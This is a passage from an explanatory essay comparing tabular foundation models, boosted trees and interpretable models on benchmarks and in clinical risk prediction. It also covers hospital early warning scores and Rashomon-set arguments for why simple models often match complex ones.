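| XGBoost, default | Boosted trees | 1000 | 17.6% | 7 | 1.4 |
| Linear, tuned ensemble | Linear | 889 | 26.3% | 204 | 0.9 |
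| Linear, default | Linear | 792 | 29.7% | 6 | 0.2 |

TabPFN-2.6 is somewhat better than its figures suggest, because the researchers gave it a random forest's score on the 22 tables that exceeded its limits. Even so, the best classical model, CatBoost, is close to the best deep ones. It would beat RealMLP in about 39% of comparisons, and it trains in a third of the time.

The linear model is much further behind and would beat RealMLP only about 9% of the time. Its improvability is 26.3%, so a user whose linear model had an AUROC of 0.900 could expect about 0.926 from the best model. Linear models still came first on the equivalent of about six of the 142 datasets, so they are sometimes the right choice even on accuracy alone.

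The linear model is also the only one of the eleven that a person might be able to read, but the benchmark's implementation isn't fully readable. Even the default version typically averages eight linear models, each trained on a different part of the data. If a table contains text, a language model first converts each text entry into 32 numbers with no obvious meaning.

Four of the ten researchers behind BeyondArena work for Prior Labs, the company that makes TabPFN. Two others helped create TabICLv2, and one of them also helped create RealMLP. These six have an interest in the finding that foundation models win on half of the datasets. The finding that these models struggle with large and grouped data is more credible because it doesn't serve that interest.

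### The leaderboard in late 2026

Prior Labs worked on those weaknesses in TabPFN-3.5, which it released in September 2026. The model has 220 million parameters, about four times as many as TabPFN-3, and accepts up to a million rows and 6,000 columns. The company also changed the artificial tables it trains the model on, so that more of them have test rows from a group that is absent from the training rows.

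The new model ranks first overall on BeyondArena. On tables with up to 100,000 rows, it matches the best conventional models even on grouped and temporal splits. With larger tables included, tuned conventional networks still lead on grouped, temporal and large data, but by less than before.

Part of the improvement on grouped data comes from giving some models extra information. On many of these tasks, BeyondArena deletes the column that identifies the group, such as the hospital. Prior Labs restored this column for its own models and Google's TabFM, which moved TabPFN-3.5 from sixth place to first on the smaller grouped tables. The company argues that this is fair because conventional models already benefit from the group structure during tuning. It found no other model that gained from the extra column, but tested only their default versions.

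In September 2026, TabPFN-3.5-Thinking, a slower version of TabPFN-3.5, had the highest Elo on TabArena, at 1910. The standard TabPFN-3.5 had 1866, Google's TabFM+ 1823, RealMLP 1474 and the best boosted trees 1404. These ratings aren't comparable with BeyondArena's, since default XGBoost has 1203 on TabArena and 1000 on BeyondArena. The Thinking version beat RealMLP on 96% of TabArena's test splits but only 79% of BeyondArena's, so its lead is smaller on BeyondArena's data, which better resembles practice.

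The Thinking version of TabPFN-3.5 is a black box both because Prior Labs keeps its workings secret and because it is too complex for people to understand. Formal verification is also unlikely to work, since even the standard TabPFN-3.5 is larger than any network in the 2026 verification competition.

Boosted trees still outperform foundation models on some tables. The blog post *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* discusses TabBench V2, a benchmark of 189 classification tasks from the Paris company NeuralkAI, on which the latest foundation models win about 83% of the time. In a small decision tree summarising the results, the company recommends a foundation model for tables with fewer than 44,000 rows and fewer than 15% categorical columns. It recommends boosted trees for smaller tables with a higher share of categorical columns and for larger tables with two outcomes, and tuned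 networks for larger tables with many or unbalanced outcomes. TabBench V2 uses only random splits and has no tables over 150,000 rows.

### How far readable models trail

TabBench V2 left out even logistic regression, an omission the blog post describes as regrettable. Research on interpretable models tends to leave out complex models instead. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets but included no boosted trees or foundation models for comparison. Nine of the methods predict a number and seven predict a yes-or-no outcome, with four types of model appearing in both groups.

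When the task was to predict a number, the models ranked in a clear order, with the explainable boosting machine (EBM) first. EBM is a GAM that uses boosting to fit its curves and can add a few terms that combine two inputs. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, and IGANN, a GAM that uses a neural network to fit its curves, came next. Ordinary linear models, decision trees and methods that predict from the most similar past cases did worse.

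For yes-or-no outcomes, EBM had only a slight lead, and most of the other methods performed about equally well. Billa and colleagues tried to predict which method would do best from a dataset's size, balance and other properties. This worked fairly well for numerical outcomes but hardly at all for yes-or-no ones. A hospital that wants a readable model for deciding which patients to treat therefore has to build several and compare them.

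They also tested the models on data unlike the training data. In one test, they removed a quarter of the range of outcomes from the training data and had the models predict cases from that quarter. EBM, symbolic regression and IGANN still performed best, while decision trees and linear models with added polynomial terms fell behind. This evidence is useful for judging safety because few comparisons of readable models use anything other than a random split of the data.

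The more flexible readable methods took 10 to 100 times as long to train as the simplest ones. GOSDT, which searches for the best small decision tree, took about 100 times as long as the usual step-by-step method. Its trees were much smaller but slightly less accurate. These training times are still short, because the final run was limited to five minutes on one processor core, although choosing the settings took longer.

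*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel et al., 2025) focused on generalized additive models (GAMs). Billa and colleagues describe its results as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off, and they chose EBM and IGANN for their own study because both had combined accuracy with interpretability well in the Kruschel study. But newer foundation models have since raised the standard that an interpretable model has to match.

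*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (October 2026) measures the gap most directly. It tests readable, classical and deep models on the classification tasks from four benchmarks. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions.

| Benchmark | Datasets | TabICLv2 | CatBoost | EBM | Logistic regression | EBM's gap to TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
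| CC-18 | 69 | 87.2 | 84.9 | 84.0 | 76.4 | 3.2 |
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 88.0 | 86.6 | 86.5 | 80.6 | 1.5 |
| TALENT | 181 | 83.0 | 79.9 | 77.9 | 73.8 | 5.1 |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 83.9 | 82.4 | 82.5 | 78.0 | 1.4 |

EBM is about as accurate as CatBoost on TabArena-Lite and BeyondArena, but trails it by 0.9 points on CC-18 and 2.0 points on TALENT. A designer who chooses EBM over boosted trees therefore gives up little or no accuracy and gets a model whose curves people can inspect. Choosing EBM over a foundation model sacrifices more accuracy, since it makes 51 more errors per 1,000 cases than TabICLv2 on TALENT and 14 more on BeyondArena.

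Logistic regression scores 6 to 11 points below TabICLv2, but switching to EBM closes 70–80% of that gap on three of the benchmarks and 45% on TALENT. Much of the loss therefore comes from logistic regression's straight-line effects rather than from readability itself. Treating logistic regression as representative of all readable models greatly overestimates how much performance is lost by requiring readability.

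The gap is wider when the task is to predict a number. On 119 TALENT datasets, TabICLv2's typical error was 0.48 standard deviations of the outcome, compared with 0.54 for CatBoost, 0.60 for EBM and 0.70 for a linear model. EBM's error was about 25% larger than TabICLv2's.

All of these comparisons used at most 1,600 training rows per dataset. Foundation models work best on small tables, so the results may exaggerate their advantage over EBM on larger ones. But a large table may also contain complicated interactions that boosted trees can learn and a GAM can't.

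### Foundation models designed to be readable

Some researchers hope to avoid the choice by making foundation models more interpretable. Miftachov and colleagues propose KernelICL, which replaces TabICL's small final network with an explicit weighted average of past outcomes. A doctor could then see which past patients determined a prediction and how much each one counted.

KernelICL was 82.9% accurate on 55 TALENT datasets, compared with 83.1% for a single TabICL model and 83.3% for the usual ensemble of them. But at that accuracy, it spread its weight over the equivalent of 29% of the training rows. With a table of 1,000 past patients, a doctor would have to review about 290 records to check one prediction. Miftachov and colleagues also tried a version that uses only the five most similar cases, which a doctor could read, but accuracy fell to 81.3%.

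Even with five records, a doctor can't see why those patients count as similar, because the network compares lists of 512 numbers. Some evidence suggests that its choices are sensible. On a well-known diabetes dataset, the five patients KernelICL chose were closer to the new patient in glucose and body mass index, the main risk factors, than the five chosen by a standard method that treats all inputs alike. KernelICL was right for 75.3% of the test patients, compared with 68.8% for the standard method.

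*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* introduces TICL³, which produces a linear formula for each case. TICL³ first fits one formula to the foundation model's predictions for the whole table. For each new case, it then finds the 400 most similar rows and fits a correction to them. It trails TabICLv2 by only 0.3 to 1.6 points on the four benchmarks above and beats EBM on all of them.

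However, the system needs the corrections to reach that accuracy. On ten of the datasets, the shared formula was 76.1% accurate on its own and 89.9% accurate with the corrections. People can study the shared formula before using the system, as they can study a GAM's curves, but the corrections don't exist until a new case arrives, and they depend on which rows the network picks as similar. Even an input with a weight of zero in the final formula can affect the prediction by changing which rows the network picks.

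The researchers also tested TICL³ on artificial tasks where they knew which inputs determined the outcome. They scored each method on how well its most heavily weighted inputs matched the true ones, with 1 as a perfect match. TICL³ averaged 0.54, while LIME, a post-hoc explainer, averaged 0.71 when applied to TabICLv2. The researchers point out that TICL³'s weights, unlike LIME's scores, determine the prediction. But the result shows that a formula can accurately describe how a model computed its prediction and still be a poor guide to which inputs determined the outcome.

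KernelICL and TICL³ make the last step of a prediction readable, but a large network still computes the earlier steps. This helps a doctor who wants to check one prediction against similar patients, but not an engineer who needs to know in advance how the system will behave for every possible input. The engineer could work that out from a small tree or a GAM.

### What a leaderboard hides

Elo depends on how often one model beats another, but not on the margin. Suppose model A beats model B by 0.001 AUROC on 90 of 100 datasets and loses by 0.1 on the other ten. A's Elo would be about 380 points higher, although B has the better average AUROC. On BeyondArena, RealMLP has the highest Elo, TabPFN-2.6 has the lowest improvability, and TabICLv2 comes first on the most datasets, so which of the three ranks best depends on the metric.

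Improvability has a different flaw because it magnifies tiny differences on easy tasks. If one model has an AUROC of 0.998 and another has 0.999, the first has an improvability of 50%, because switching to the second would halve its error. On TabArena, TabFM+ has a lower (better) improvability than TabPFN-3.5, 5.8% against 7.0%. *TabPFN-3.5* traces most of this gap to two datasets, on food contamination and company bankruptcy, where the AUROCs are above 0.997.

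Leaderboard scores also don't always reflect calibration. BeyondArena scores yes-or-no tasks by AUROC, which ignores calibration, but scores tasks with three or more outcomes by a measure that penalises poor calibration. When the researchers applied a standard correction to the predictions on the latter tasks, most models improved, especially tree-based ones, while RealMLP and TabPFN-2.6 got worse. Some of the networks' lead over trees on these tasks may therefore come from the trees' poor calibration, which users can easily correct.

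The choice of split can matter even more. When the researchers randomly split a grouped dataset about which molecules are musks, almost every model's error fell to about zero, because rows from the same groups appeared in both the training and test data. A test like this can make a poor model look as good as an excellent one. Yet *Beyond IID* notes that most earlier benchmarks used random splits, often on data that didn't suit them. Its own grouped results come from only 18 datasets, and just 5% of the differences between pairs of methods are statistically reliable. A hospital that wants to buy a model trained elsewhere has little evidence about which type would work best.

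Average scores can also hide the rare failures that matter most in safety-critical tasks. For example, a chemical plant might test two models that predict which pumps will fail, using data on 100 pumps that failed and thousands that didn't. The first model ranks 99 of the failing pumps above every healthy one and the other failing pump below every healthy one, so its AUROC is 0.99. The second ranks every failing pump above 98.9% of the healthy ones, so its AUROC is 0.989. The first model would place higher on a leaderboard, but the plant would have to inspect every pump to catch all 100 failures with it. With the second model, the plant could catch them all by inspecting the failing pumps and only 1.1% of the healthy ones.

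## Do simpler models match deep learning in medicine?

Boosted trees usually predict about as well as the best deep networks on tables of patient data. Logistic regression, which a doctor can read, matches both on some tasks and does much worse on others. Among the early warning systems that hospitals use, a points score that a nurse can add up has outperformed one widely sold AI product and done worse than another. Deep learning has a much clearer advantage on medical images.

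### The 2019 review

In *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) collected 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that built both a logistic regression and a machine learning model to predict the same clinical outcome. The reviewers checked each of the 282 usable comparisons in these studies for five sources of bias, such as tuning a model on the test patients or giving one model more predictors than the other.

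In the 145 comparisons that passed all five checks, the average difference in AUROC was zero. In the other 137, machine learning was ahead by enough to raise an AUROC from 0.80 to 0.85. Much of its apparent advantage may therefore have come from unfair tests. The average of zero is uncertain, though. If logistic regression scored 0.80, the review's 95% interval would put the machine learning average between 0.77 and 0.83.

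The review provides little evidence about modern deep learning. Of the 26 studies that used neural networks, 22 used a single hidden layer. The typical dataset had 1,250 patients and eight events (such as deaths) per predictor, which is very little data for a flexible model. Many of the logistic regressions may also have been cruder than necessary, because only seven of the 71 studies clearly checked whether any predictor had a curved effect.

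The review supports logistic regression rather than readable models in general, because single decision trees, which are also readable, performed worse than the other machine learning methods. Its evidence is almost entirely about how well models rank patients by risk, because 79% of the studies did not address calibration.

### Three comparisons from 2026

Researchers have since repeated the comparison with tabular foundation models, the pretrained networks that now lead general leaderboards. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) used public data, mostly on cancer. *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used records from one Chinese hospital. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim,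 2026) used simulated patients, so each prediction could be compared with the patient's true risk.

| | Shaktah and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Ebrahim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 12 tasks from 8 public datasets | 8 tasks from one hospital | 48 core scenarios and 1,000 random designs |
| Patients per task | 788–139,528 | 289–1,741 | 150–4,000 |
| Foundation models | TabPFN v2.5 | TabPFN | TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2, Mitra-v2 |
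| Main rivals | Best of 12 established models | Logistic regression and tree ensembles | Penalized logistic regression |
| Main measure | AUROC | AUROC | Distance from true risk |
| Result for TabPFN | Ahead on 2 tasks, behind on 10 | First on 5 tasks of 8 | Equivalent in 44 core scenarios, better in 4 |

The first result looks worse for TabPFN than it is, because on each task Shaktah and colleagues compared it with whichever of the twelve other models had the highest AUROC. If all thirteen models were equally good, TabPFN would come first by chance on about one task in twelve. It came first on two, and most of the differences in either direction were smaller than 0.02. The researchers also tested every model on the same held-out patients each time, so their confidence intervals don't show whether the models would rank the same way on new patients.

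Tree ensembles won all twelve tasks. LightGBM, a boosting program, won six, another boosting program won four, and CatBoost and a random forest won one each. Logistic regression and a single decision tree were also tested, but neither won a task. The study is therefore evidence for classical methods, but not for interpretable ones.

The comparison may have been unfair to logistic regression, however, because the researchers replaced missing values with −9. A tree can separate the patients with missing values using one yes-or-no test, while logistic regression treats −9 as a real measurement and fits a slope through it.

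Shaktah and colleagues list 21 earlier clinical studies of TabPFN. Seven favoured TabPFN, seven favoured established methods and seven gave mixed results. Differences in how each team prepared its data and tuned its models could explain some of the disagreement.

The size and variety of the data may better explain which models perform best. *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) found that foundation models ranked well on twelve small and medium clinical datasets, but boosted trees overtook most of them on two large intensive care databases. Several older deep networks ranked below logistic regression on the large databases. A foundation model with the researchers' own add-on, which learns to pick out relevant past patients, had the best average rank there.

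Brima and Atemkeng (2026), in *An empirical study of machine learning robustness and scalability*, found a similar split between two American databases. Foundation models ranked best on emergency visits to a single Boston hospital, and XGBoost on intensive care stays from many hospitals. The researchers tuned XGBoost for each task but used the foundation models as supplied, which is how most hospitals would probably use them.

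None of these 2026 benchmarks includes a large language model, which a doctor could ask for a risk estimate based on a patient's notes. Their results for tabular foundation models don't apply to language models, which learn mainly from text rather than tables.

### How far logistic regression trails

Wu and colleagues show most clearly how logistic regression performs on small datasets, which are common in clinical research. They split each dataset into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated the whole procedure ten times. The table shows four of their eight tasks.

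| Task | Patients | Logistic regression | Best model | Gap in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained stroke, from heart ultrasound | 310 | 0.785 | 0.786 (CatBoost) | 0.001 |
| Adenomyosis, a disease of the womb | 1,192 | 0.887 | 0.901 (TabPFN) | 0.014 |
| Unexplained stroke, from laboratory tests | 289 | 0.831 | 0.887 (TabPFN) | 0.056 |
| Blood clots in intensive care | 789 | 0.693 | 0.777 (TabPFN) | 0.084 |

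The two stroke tasks have about the same number of patients, yet logistic regression matches deep learning on one and trails it by 0.056 on the other. So a hospital can't judge from sample size alone whether logistic regression will be good enough. It has to build both models and compare them, as Rudin's weaker proposal would require.

Where logistic regression trails, a deep network is rarely the only way to do better. CatBoost had an AUROC of 0.883 on the stroke task with laboratory tests and 0.775 on blood clots, both within 0.004 of TabPFN, a deep network. The other deep networks did poorly by comparison. TabNet's AUROC on the same stroke task was 0.350, which is worse than guessing. Wu and colleagues ran these networks mainly with default or recommended settings, because tuning them took about 24 hours for two small datasets.

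Neither Wu and colleagues nor Shaktah and colleagues tested a GAM. On general benchmarks, a GAM often recovered most of the accuracy that logistic regression lost, so the gaps above probably overstate how much accuracy a readable model has to lose on some of these tasks.

The better model was not necessarily useful, even where the gap was largest. At the alarm threshold that Wu and colleagues used for blood clots, logistic regression caught 0.3% of the patients who had clots, and TabPFN caught 8%. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also cause more false alarms. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, a viewpoint from November 2025, argues that better data would improve such models more than greater complexity would.

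### Are the predicted risks right?

A doctor who treats every patient with a predicted risk above 20% needs those predictions to be accurate, and a model with a good AUROC can still get them wrong. Real records show only whether a patient had the event, not how likely it was, so researchers have to estimate calibration by grouping or smoothing outcomes. Ebrahim avoided this problem by generating each patient's outcome from a formula that gives the exact risk.

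The 48 core scenarios all have eight predictors and combine four kinds of formula, three event rates (3%, 10% and 30%) and four training sizes (200, 500, 1,000 and 3,000 patients). The main comparison model was a logistic regression with a penalty that keeps its weights from becoming extreme when few patients have the event. A person can read it just like an ordinary logistic regression.

Ebrahim registered the rules for judging the results before running the simulation. Two models counted as equivalent if the difference in their average error was clearly below 1 percentage point, or 0.3 points when only 3% of patients had the event. By this rule, TabPFN-3.5 matched logistic regression in 44 scenarios. It did better in the four with 200 patients and a 3% event rate, where the models had only about six events to learn from.

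However, the equivalence margins are wide. In 12 of the 48 scenarios, even a model that predicted every patient's true risk exactly would have counted as equivalent to logistic regression. When most risks are low, "equivalent" models could therefore still differ by enough to matter to a doctor.

The core scenarios also favour logistic regression. One of the four formulas has exactly the linear effects that logistic regression assumes, and none has more than eight predictors. Ebrahim therefore generated another 1,000 random designs, with 4 to 30 predictors and varying amounts of curvature and interaction. Each of the three foundation models beat logistic regression by more than 1 percentage point in 25–38% of these designs, and none did worse by that much in any design. Most of the wins came from small datasets with many predictors.

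The two sets of results disagreed, and under the registered plan the random designs then count as the general finding. The 44 out of 48 is therefore less important than it first appears. Foundation models have a real advantage when patients are few and predictors are many. But Ebrahim fitted a model to the random designs, and it predicted that with 3,000 patients, foundation models would do slightly worse than logistic regression.

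Logistic regression was overconfident on small samples. With 200 patients and a 10% event rate, its typical calibration slope was about 0.74, where 1 is ideal. If this were its only error, a patient with a predicted risk of 5% would have a true risk of about 10%, and one with a predicted risk of 80% would have a true risk of about 74%. TabPFN-3.5 erred in the opposite direction, with predicted risks that were slightly too moderate. A GAM did worst of all the methods with 200 patients, so its extra flexibility is a disadvantage when data are scarce.

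More data helped, but even with 3,000 patients and event rates of 10% or 30%, only 63–83% of samples produced a well-calibrated model, whether the method was logistic regression, TabPFN-3.5 or Mitra-v2. At a 3% event rate, only 35–50% did.

TabICLv2 did much worse because of a setting few users would notice. The model divides its raw outputs by 0.9 before converting them to probabilities, which makes its predictions more extreme. With 3,000 patients and a 3% event rate, it understated the average risk by about a fifth. In tests at a 10% event rate, changing 0.9 to 1 raised the share of well-calibrated samples from 8–13% to 62–71%.

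No method predicted risk accurately when the event rate changed between populations. Ebrahim also trained the models on real stroke patients, 80% of whom died or became dependent, and tested them on a group in which 55% did. The predicted risks were off by 20–22 percentage points on average. Refitting two numbers, the overall level and the slope, on 500 local patients reduced the error to about 2 points. A hospital that buys a model trained elsewhere would need this step whether the model is readable or a black box.

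### Early warning scores in hospitals

The comparisons so far test methods on the same inputs, but hospitals buy finished products, which also differ in the data they use. At Yale, Edelson and colleagues compared three points-based scores (NEWS, NEWS2 and the older MEWS) with three commercial AI scores. One of the AI scores was the Epic Deterioration Index, sold by the largest American supplier of hospital records software. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* reports that hundreds of hospitals use the index.

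To make the scores comparable, the researchers gave each two alarm thresholds. They set the lower threshold to catch about the same share of deteriorating patients as a NEWS of 5, and the upper one to give about the same rate of false alarms as a NEWS of 7. The table shows the share of alarms that came within 24 hours of a ward death or a transfer to intensive care.

| Score | Type | AUROC | Correct alarms, lower threshold | Correct alarms, upper threshold | Median warning, upper threshold |
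|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | Boosted trees | 0.895 | 17.3% | 23.3% | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | Points | 0.831 | 8.7% | 15.8% | 6 hours |
| NEWS | Points | 0.829 | 9.5% | 19.1% | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | Commercial AI | 0.828 | 6.9% | 16.6% | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Commercial AI | 0.808 | 6.3% | 14.5% | 1 hour |
| MEWS | Points | 0.757 | 8.2% | 16.9% | 5 hours |

At the lower threshold, about one NEWS alarm in 11 was correct, compared with one in 16 for Epic's index and one in 6 for eCART. The Rothman Index's median warning time was zero because it missed more than half of the deteriorations at the upper threshold, and each missed patient counts as zero hours of warning.

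NEWS thus outperformed a black-box index that many more hospitals could turn on with a few clicks. When the comparison appeared in 2024, Epic had not published a study of how it developed the index, so outsiders could not easily tell why the index did worse.

But a better black box, eCART, beat NEWS by a wide margin at Yale. This is not an isolated result, since complex models have also ranked patients better than NEWS in South Korea and Denmark. Some of eCART's advantage comes from using dozens of measurements that NEWS lacks, including trends. Two of its most heavily weighted inputs are the highest breathing rate and the lowest systolic blood pressure of the past 24 hours. A computer could add both to a points score, and the score would still be readable. Nobody at Yale tested such a score, so we can't tell how much of the 0.066 gap between eCART and NEWS comes from the boosted trees themselves.

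The researchers were not neutral either. Four of the people who ran the comparison also developed eCART, according to the author list of Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*. AgileMD, the company that obtained US clearance for eCART, is listed as an affiliation in both papers. Epic's index is a rival product, so its poor result also suits the researchers.

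Edelson and colleagues acknowledge that Epic's index appeared to beat NEWS in two earlier studies, at the University of Michigan and Vanderbilt University. The Vanderbilt study counted a call to the hospital's rapid response team as a deterioration. Staff who could see Epic's score may have called the team because of it, which would make the score look more accurate than it was. Alarms can also make a score look less accurate, because if an alarm leads a doctor to treat a patient in time to prevent deterioration, a study counts that useful alarm as a false one.

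The more recent *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) found that Epic's deterioration index had an average AUROC of 0.79 across seven studies, close to the 0.80 in Epic's own tests, although two-thirds of the patients came from the Yale study. For its sepsis model, Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76–0.83, but outside studies averaged 0.65, with individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. The review did not compare these models with points scores, but it shows that a model can perform much worse in hospitals than its supplier reports.

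The best score also depends on the purpose. *Early Warning Scores in Emergency Department Patients Aged 80 Years or Older* (Covino, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues, 2026) compared five scores in 50,645 Italian patients. NEWS had the highest AUROC, but REMS was better calibrated. A nurse deciding whom to see first might prefer NEWS, while a doctor discussing a patient's chances with the family might prefer REMS.

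### Do patients benefit?

A more accurate score saves lives only if staff respond to it in a way that changes what happens to the patient. None of the comparisons above measured whether they did, and the direct evidence for this is weak for both readable scores and black-box models.

*Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* (Scott, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of what happened when hospitals used NEWS or NEWS2. Together, the 11 studies with usable figures on deaths in hospital found 21% lower odds of dying. If 30 in 1,000 patients would have died without the score, this would mean about 24 deaths with it. But 17 of the 20 studies compared a hospital before and after the change, so their results would include the effects of any other improvements in care over the same period. Only one was a randomized trial. The reviewers rated the certainty of the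 evidence on deaths as low.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* cites a review that found only one trial of automated scores with individual patients randomized. The score in that trial made no significant difference to transfers to intensive care. Larger studies of an earlier version of eCART and of a system at the Californian health provider Kaiser Permanente found lower death rates after hospitals introduced them, but the studies did not randomize patients.

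Edelson and colleagues describe a small study at Stanford University in which Epic's index may have helped. The alarm was set at 65 points, and patients who crossed that threshold appeared less likely to need emergency care than those who did not, presumably because staff had stepped in. But at Yale, an alarm set that high would have caught only 30% of deteriorations.

Edelson and colleagues add that nobody knows how many of the patients these scores flag are ones staff were already worried about. If nurses are already watching most of them closely, even a large gain in AUROC might prevent very few deaths.

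## Why can a simple model predict as well as a complex one?

On the clinical tasks above, logistic regression sometimes tied with the best deep network and sometimes trailed far behind. Ties are most likely when chance has a large effect on the outcome, because chance limits how accurate any model can be and shrinks the differences between models. This helps explain why simple models do well at predicting rearrests or children's school grades. It is not a reason to expect them to do well on tasks where the inputs almost always determine the answer, such as recognising what a clear photograph shows.

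### The Rashomon set

The statistician Leo Breiman observed that a dataset often has many different good models. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, use the idea to judge, before anyone has found a good simple model, whether one is likely to exist.

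Their definition of the Rashomon set starts with a class of models *F*, such as all decision trees with seven levels. Let *L*(*f*) be a model's error on the training data, for example the share of cases it gets wrong, and let *g* be the model in *F* with the lowest error. For a chosen margin θ, the Rashomon set contains every model *f* in *F* for which *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*g*) + θ. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in *F* that belong to this set.

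Suppose a ward records whether each of 100 patients has fast breathing or low blood pressure. Two of the 40 patients with neither sign deteriorate, as do 9 of the 20 with only fast breathing, 6 of the 20 with only low blood pressure, and 17 of the 20 with both. A rule can flag or ignore each of these four groups, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible rules. The best rule flags only patients with both signs and makes 20 errors. Flagging everyone with fast breathing makes 22 errors, and every other rule makes at least 28. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the Rashomon set contains two of the 16 rules, a ratio of 2/16. The second rule needs only the breathing rate, so the ward could stop using blood pressure and make 2 more errors per 100 patients.

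Real classes contain far too many models to check by hand, but Semenova, Rudin and Parr argue that if many of them are good, a smaller, simpler class probably includes at least one of the good ones. Suppose the complex class has 100,000 models, 1% of them good, and the simple class is a random sample of 500 of them. The chance that all 500 are bad is about 0.99^500, or 0.7%. A stricter calculation, which also allows for luck in the training data, shows that 526 simple models guarantee a 99% chance that the best one's training error will be close to the lowest true error in the complex class. If only 0.1% of the complex models are good, the same guarantee requires 5,156 simple models.

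The researchers acknowledge that it is artificial to assume simple models are chosen at random. They also prove a version of the result under two assumptions that are more realistic: every good complex model has a simple model close to it, and a small change in a model causes only a small change in its error. If both hold, a large Rashomon set must contain several simple models. But analysts can rarely check these assumptions on real data.

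The researchers therefore ran five methods, from logistic regression to boosted trees, on 38 public datasets. They estimated each Rashomon ratio by sampling 250,000 seven-level trees at a time. On the datasets with the largest ratios, the five methods performed within about 5 percentage points of each other and did about as well on new data as on the training data. On datasets with small ratios, the methods sometimes tied and sometimes differed widely.

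However, even the largest ratios were only about 1 in 10^39, so a random sample of simple models would need more than 10^39 members to be likely to include a good one. The random-sampling argument therefore can't explain these ties, and the simple models must lie much closer to the good ones than a random sample would. The experiment is more useful as a practical hint. If several standard methods all perform about equally well, a search for a readable model is more likely to succeed, and running those methods takes little effort.

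### How noise makes models tie

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that large Rashomon sets are common because outcomes are noisy. Noise here means variation in the recorded outcome that the inputs can't predict. It can come from chance events, such as whether a released prisoner finds a job, or from clerical errors. They cite estimates that 8% to 38.5% of the labels in real datasets are noisy.

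In the ward example, suppose chance reverses a quarter of the outcomes, so that some patients who would have stayed well deteriorate and some who would have deteriorated stay well. The table gives the average number of errors before and after these reversals.

| Rule: flag patients with | Errors per 100 | Errors per 100 with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Both signs | 20 | 35 |
| Fast breathing | 22 | 36 |
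| Low blood pressure | 28 | 39 |
| Either sign | 30 | 40 |
| Flag nobody | 34 | 42 |

Every rule becomes less accurate, but the gaps in accuracy between rules halve. When two rules disagree about a patient, one is right, and reversing the outcome makes the other right. If chance reverses a share *p* of the outcomes, the gap between any two rules is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2*p*. With the same 5-point margin, the Rashomon set now contains four rules instead of two.

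Semenova, Chen and colleagues add a second mechanism, which works through the analyst's choices in four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and chance reverses 20% of the outcomes, it will be wrong 26% of the time, and the variance of its errors rises from 0.09 to 0.19.
2. Results on limited data become less reliable. With 400 patients, this model's measured error would typically vary by 2.2 points from sample to sample, up from 1.5. A complex class contains more models that look good by luck.
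3. The analyst tests the models on held-out data, sees the problem and moves to a simpler class. When the researchers added noise to four real datasets, cross-validation chose shallower trees.
4. A larger share of the simpler class is good. The researchers prove this for decision trees under certain assumptions and found the same pattern in trees and linear models on 19 datasets.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that the third step applies even if a complex process generated the data, because the analyst still has to avoid fitting the noise.

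The fourth step is weaker evidence than it may seem. The ratio rises largely because a smaller class has fewer bad models, which doesn't show that its best model matches the best complex one. The third step addresses that more directly, but it depends on how much data the analyst has. With 40,000 patients instead of 400, sampling variation would be a tenth as large, so the analyst could safely use a more complex class. Tabular foundation models may partly avoid this problem because they don't fit their parameters to the user's table. That could explain why they did best on small datasets in Ebrahim's simulations.

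The argument is also weaker when outcomes are clean. Semenova, Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how often two models in the Rashomon set can disagree on average. With a margin of 1 percentage point, the limit is 45% of cases if the best model is wrong 30% of the time, but only 6% if it is wrong 1% of the time. Good models must then make nearly the same predictions, which leaves less room for a simple one. People almost always agree on what a clear photograph shows, so a deep network can reach a very low error that a small tree can't approach. A simple model can still do well on clean outcomes if the pattern is itself simple, as when shallow trees tell handwritten 0s from 1s.

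### Hand's argument about diminishing returns

In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), the statistician David Hand argues that a simple first model captures most of the achievable gain, and that changes in the population often erase the further gain from a more complex one.

One reason is that inputs carry overlapping information. Suppose several vital signs each have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and 0.5 with each other. By Hand's formula, one sign explains 25% of the variation in the outcome, two explain 33%, and three explain 37.5%. Adding more signs could never raise the total above 50%. If the signs were uncorrelated with each other, each of the first four would add 25 percentage points.

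Hand compared linear discriminant analysis with the best published result on ten randomly chosen datasets. Linear discriminant analysis is one of the oldest methods and, like logistic regression, adds up weighted inputs. On a diabetes dataset, always predicting the more common outcome is wrong 35.0% of the time. The linear method was wrong 22.1% of the time and the best method 19.8%, so the linear method achieved 85% of the best method's improvement. This was the lowest share among the ten datasets.

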